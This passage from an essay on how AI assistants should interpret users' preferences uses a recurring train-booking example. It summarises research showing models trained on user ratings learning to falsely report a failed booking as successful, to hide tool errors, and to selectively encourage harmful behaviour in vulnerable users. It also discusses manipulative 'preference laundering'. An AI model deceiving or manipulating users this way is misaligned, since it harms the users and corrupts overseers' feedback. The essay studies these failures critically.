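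Unlike Alpha, the assistant can also hand the decision to Nora. If she has no preference between the trains, her answer can't reveal one, but it can decide which train to take, and most people would think that her choice has more authority than a coin toss or a developer's weighting. So asking can still be worthwhile, for a reason that the 4.4 in the table doesn't measure. The question then needs careful wording, because the wording may influence her answer.

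### Pushing hard on one interpretation

A wrong or arbitrary choice of interpretation does little harm if the assistant only moves one booking, but the possible harm grows with the assistant's power. The usual version of Goodhart's law assumes that a person has true values and that a system learns an approximation to them. Optimising hard for the approximation then leads to outcomes where it differs from the true values. Steiner restates the law without assuming true values. In his version, optimising hard to make the world extremely good on one interpretation of human values often makes it bad on others.

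If Nora wants to arrive early, the seven o'clock train is a benefit, and if she wants her sleep, it is a tolerable nuisance. An assistant that controlled her whole calendar and acted only on the first interpretation might book the five o'clock train to be safe, then cancel her evenings so that she could be in bed by eight. Each step is an improvement under that interpretation but makes her life worse under nearly every other. The assistant should have stopped sooner, and we can see this without knowing which interpretation is correct.

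Steiner wants systems to respect the broad range of things that people value, to let people say how they want to be interpreted, and to be cautious about pushing the world into unfamiliar states. He thinks the idea of a person's preferences stops working in the strange situations where models of human preference begin to disagree, and he doubts that those situations contain some indescribable paradise. A commenter on the essay objects that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want AI systems to invent new technologies.

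He also concedes that methods for avoiding large effects offer little guidance about harm in ordinary situations, and Nora's situation is ordinary. Such caution would stop the assistant from cancelling her evenings, but it wouldn't help it choose which train to book.

### Fewer grumbles and the same train

Rewarding an assistant for fewer grumbles may reduce the grumbling without making the assistant any better at meeting people's preferences. For example, the assistant could describe the seven o'clock to Nora as the last seat available, or announce the change when she is too busy to reply.

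Gorman and Armstrong built a simple model of a system with this kind of incentive. It picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and earns a reward if she watches to the end. Five features of each video concern what people enjoy, such as the story, and five are tricks that keep people watching, such as cliffhangers. The chance that she finishes the video is

exp(−Δ*ᴿ*² − Δ*ᵖ*²)

where Δ*ᴿ* is the distance between the video and her tastes, and Δ*ᵖ* is the distance between its tricks and the ones that work on her. Only the match with her tastes does her any good. Compared with spending the time on something else, a video is worth 10 − 100 × Δ*ᴿ*² to her.

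The results are averages over 150 simulated users. A system that knew both the users' tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them worse off by about 2.4 points a video. One that always chose the video they would most enjoy got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off by about 3 points a video. A system that started out knowing just their tastes did less harm at first, then more as it learned which tricks worked. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their values. The size of the gap depends on figures they chose and on their assumption that nobody benefits from a cliffhanger, but the model does show how a system can serve a person worse as it learns more about her.

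*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in actual language models. The researchers repeatedly retrained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip with questions such as whether New York was a good idea in such weather. Sometimes it carried on as if it had never tried to book. Anyone looking only at the ratings would have thought the service was improving.

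In another task, the model played a therapist to users tempted by things like drugs or theft. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background that they were gullible or dependent on it. It encouraged them and behaved properly with everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Further safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

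All of these users were language models, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. They claim only that the ratings are plausible for some minority of real people. This is easier to accept for the booking task than for the therapy task, because people who can't see an error may be pleased with the system that hid it. Nora, for example, may be pleased until she gets to the station and finds the mistake.

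An assistant could also stop Nora's grumbling by changing what she wants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this danger "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts its users' wishes towards its own ends and then appears to serve those wishes. If a railway with empty early trains paid for Nora's assistant, the assistant might lead her to ask for the seven o'clock train within a year.

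### People like Nora

The assistant began with a probability of 0.7 that Nora would be pleased. If it had no history with her, it probably based that figure on other people who resemble her. King (2019), in *Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition*, argues that there can be something wrong with predicting in this way even when the prediction is right. He calls it presumptuous to attribute an aim to someone mainly on the evidence that they have some characteristic and that most people with that characteristic have the aim.

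In King's example, a student named Celina is given a job selling university merchandise. Her parents might have picked it for her while she was away, knowing that she thrives on new experiences. Or an administrator might have picked it because he thinks most women are too timid to patrol a car park and that a cheerful, attractive woman will enjoy the attention at events. Celina would have chosen the job herself in either case, but only the administrator seems to have wronged her. Though King grants that statistics about similar people may sometimes predict preferences more accurately, he objects that relying on them ignores the person as an individual.

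An assistant can also attribute too specific a preference to someone, and this mistake is easy to overlook. Nora may only want to reach her meeting on time, which a fast train at eight would do as well as the one at seven. If the assistant assumes she wants the seven o'clock train in particular, she'll take it because it gets her there on time, and the assistant will record a success. King points out that such over-specific attributions produce no error signal, and that specific aims tend to be stable once a person has adopted them. Nora may therefore come to want the seven o'clock train because the assistant assumed she did.

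An assistant that has just met Nora can hardly avoid relying on what it knows about other people, and King accepts that this may be necessary when there is nothing else to go on. His objection to it is stronger once the assistant has a year of her bookings to draw on. He contrasts relying on other people with reasoning about the particular person. For example, when somebody buys a swimsuit and a shampoo that removes chlorine, an observer can work out that she is going to a pool. When a language model interprets Nora's grumble, it is hard to tell from its answer whether it is reasoning about her or matching her to similar speakers.

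### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards that suit its social role instead of aiming to satisfy people's preferences. The people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. They argue that preferences shift over time, vary with context and are sometimes incomplete, and so often don't determine what the assistant should do. In their view, human annotators already apply such standards when they judge whether a chatbot's answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, since those judgments aren't simply about what the annotators would like for themselves.

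The standard for an assistant would be the ideal of a good assistant, which does not claim to be certain what a person wants. When her options are hard to compare, it gives her the information she needs and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It respects the values behind her requests and lets them develop without manipulating her. It also considers other people's interests and may refuse to harm them on her behalf.

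By this standard, the assistant probably went wrong before Nora said anything, when it moved her without asking. A good human assistant would have told her that the nine o'clock might make her late and let her decide. The standard also handles deference better than assistance games do. If Nora says "put me back on the nine", a good assistant does so even when it is 95% sure that she'll regret it, because its role leaves the final decision about her trains to her. It no longer has to weigh her instruction against the other evidence about what would please her.

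Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for some narrow tasks, such as travel planning, where people usually know how to trade time against comfort and a reward function can therefore represent what they want. That is surely true of many travellers, but Nora may be undecided even about a train. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry more about an assistant that adds up its rewards across every situation, because it would gain by steering people towards requests that are easy to satisfy. They suggest systems that act on definite preferences within each context but have no preference between one series of contexts and another, though they admit that nobody yet knows how to build these at scale.

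Standards for a role don't remove the need to interpret Nora. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn what each user prefers, and treat how to help her, given those preferences, as a separate question. People also have to interpret the standards. Julia Li notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) that nurses and physicians share principles such as autonomy and justice, but nurses may be trained to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus more on diagnosis and treatment. Respect for Nora's autonomy could mean asking before every change or not bothering her with questions about trains. Li also warns that if communities must work out these norms for themselves, the results may depend on whether they have the institutions to do it.

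Some norms are much easier to check than preferences. Anyone with the assistant's records can see whether it told Nora before it changed her booking, and whether it changed the booking back when she asked. But if the rule is to reverse any change she objects to, somebody has to decide whether "great, up at six again" is an objection. A rule that counts only explicit requests avoids that difficulty, but if Nora hates to make a fuss, it leaves her on a train she dislikes.
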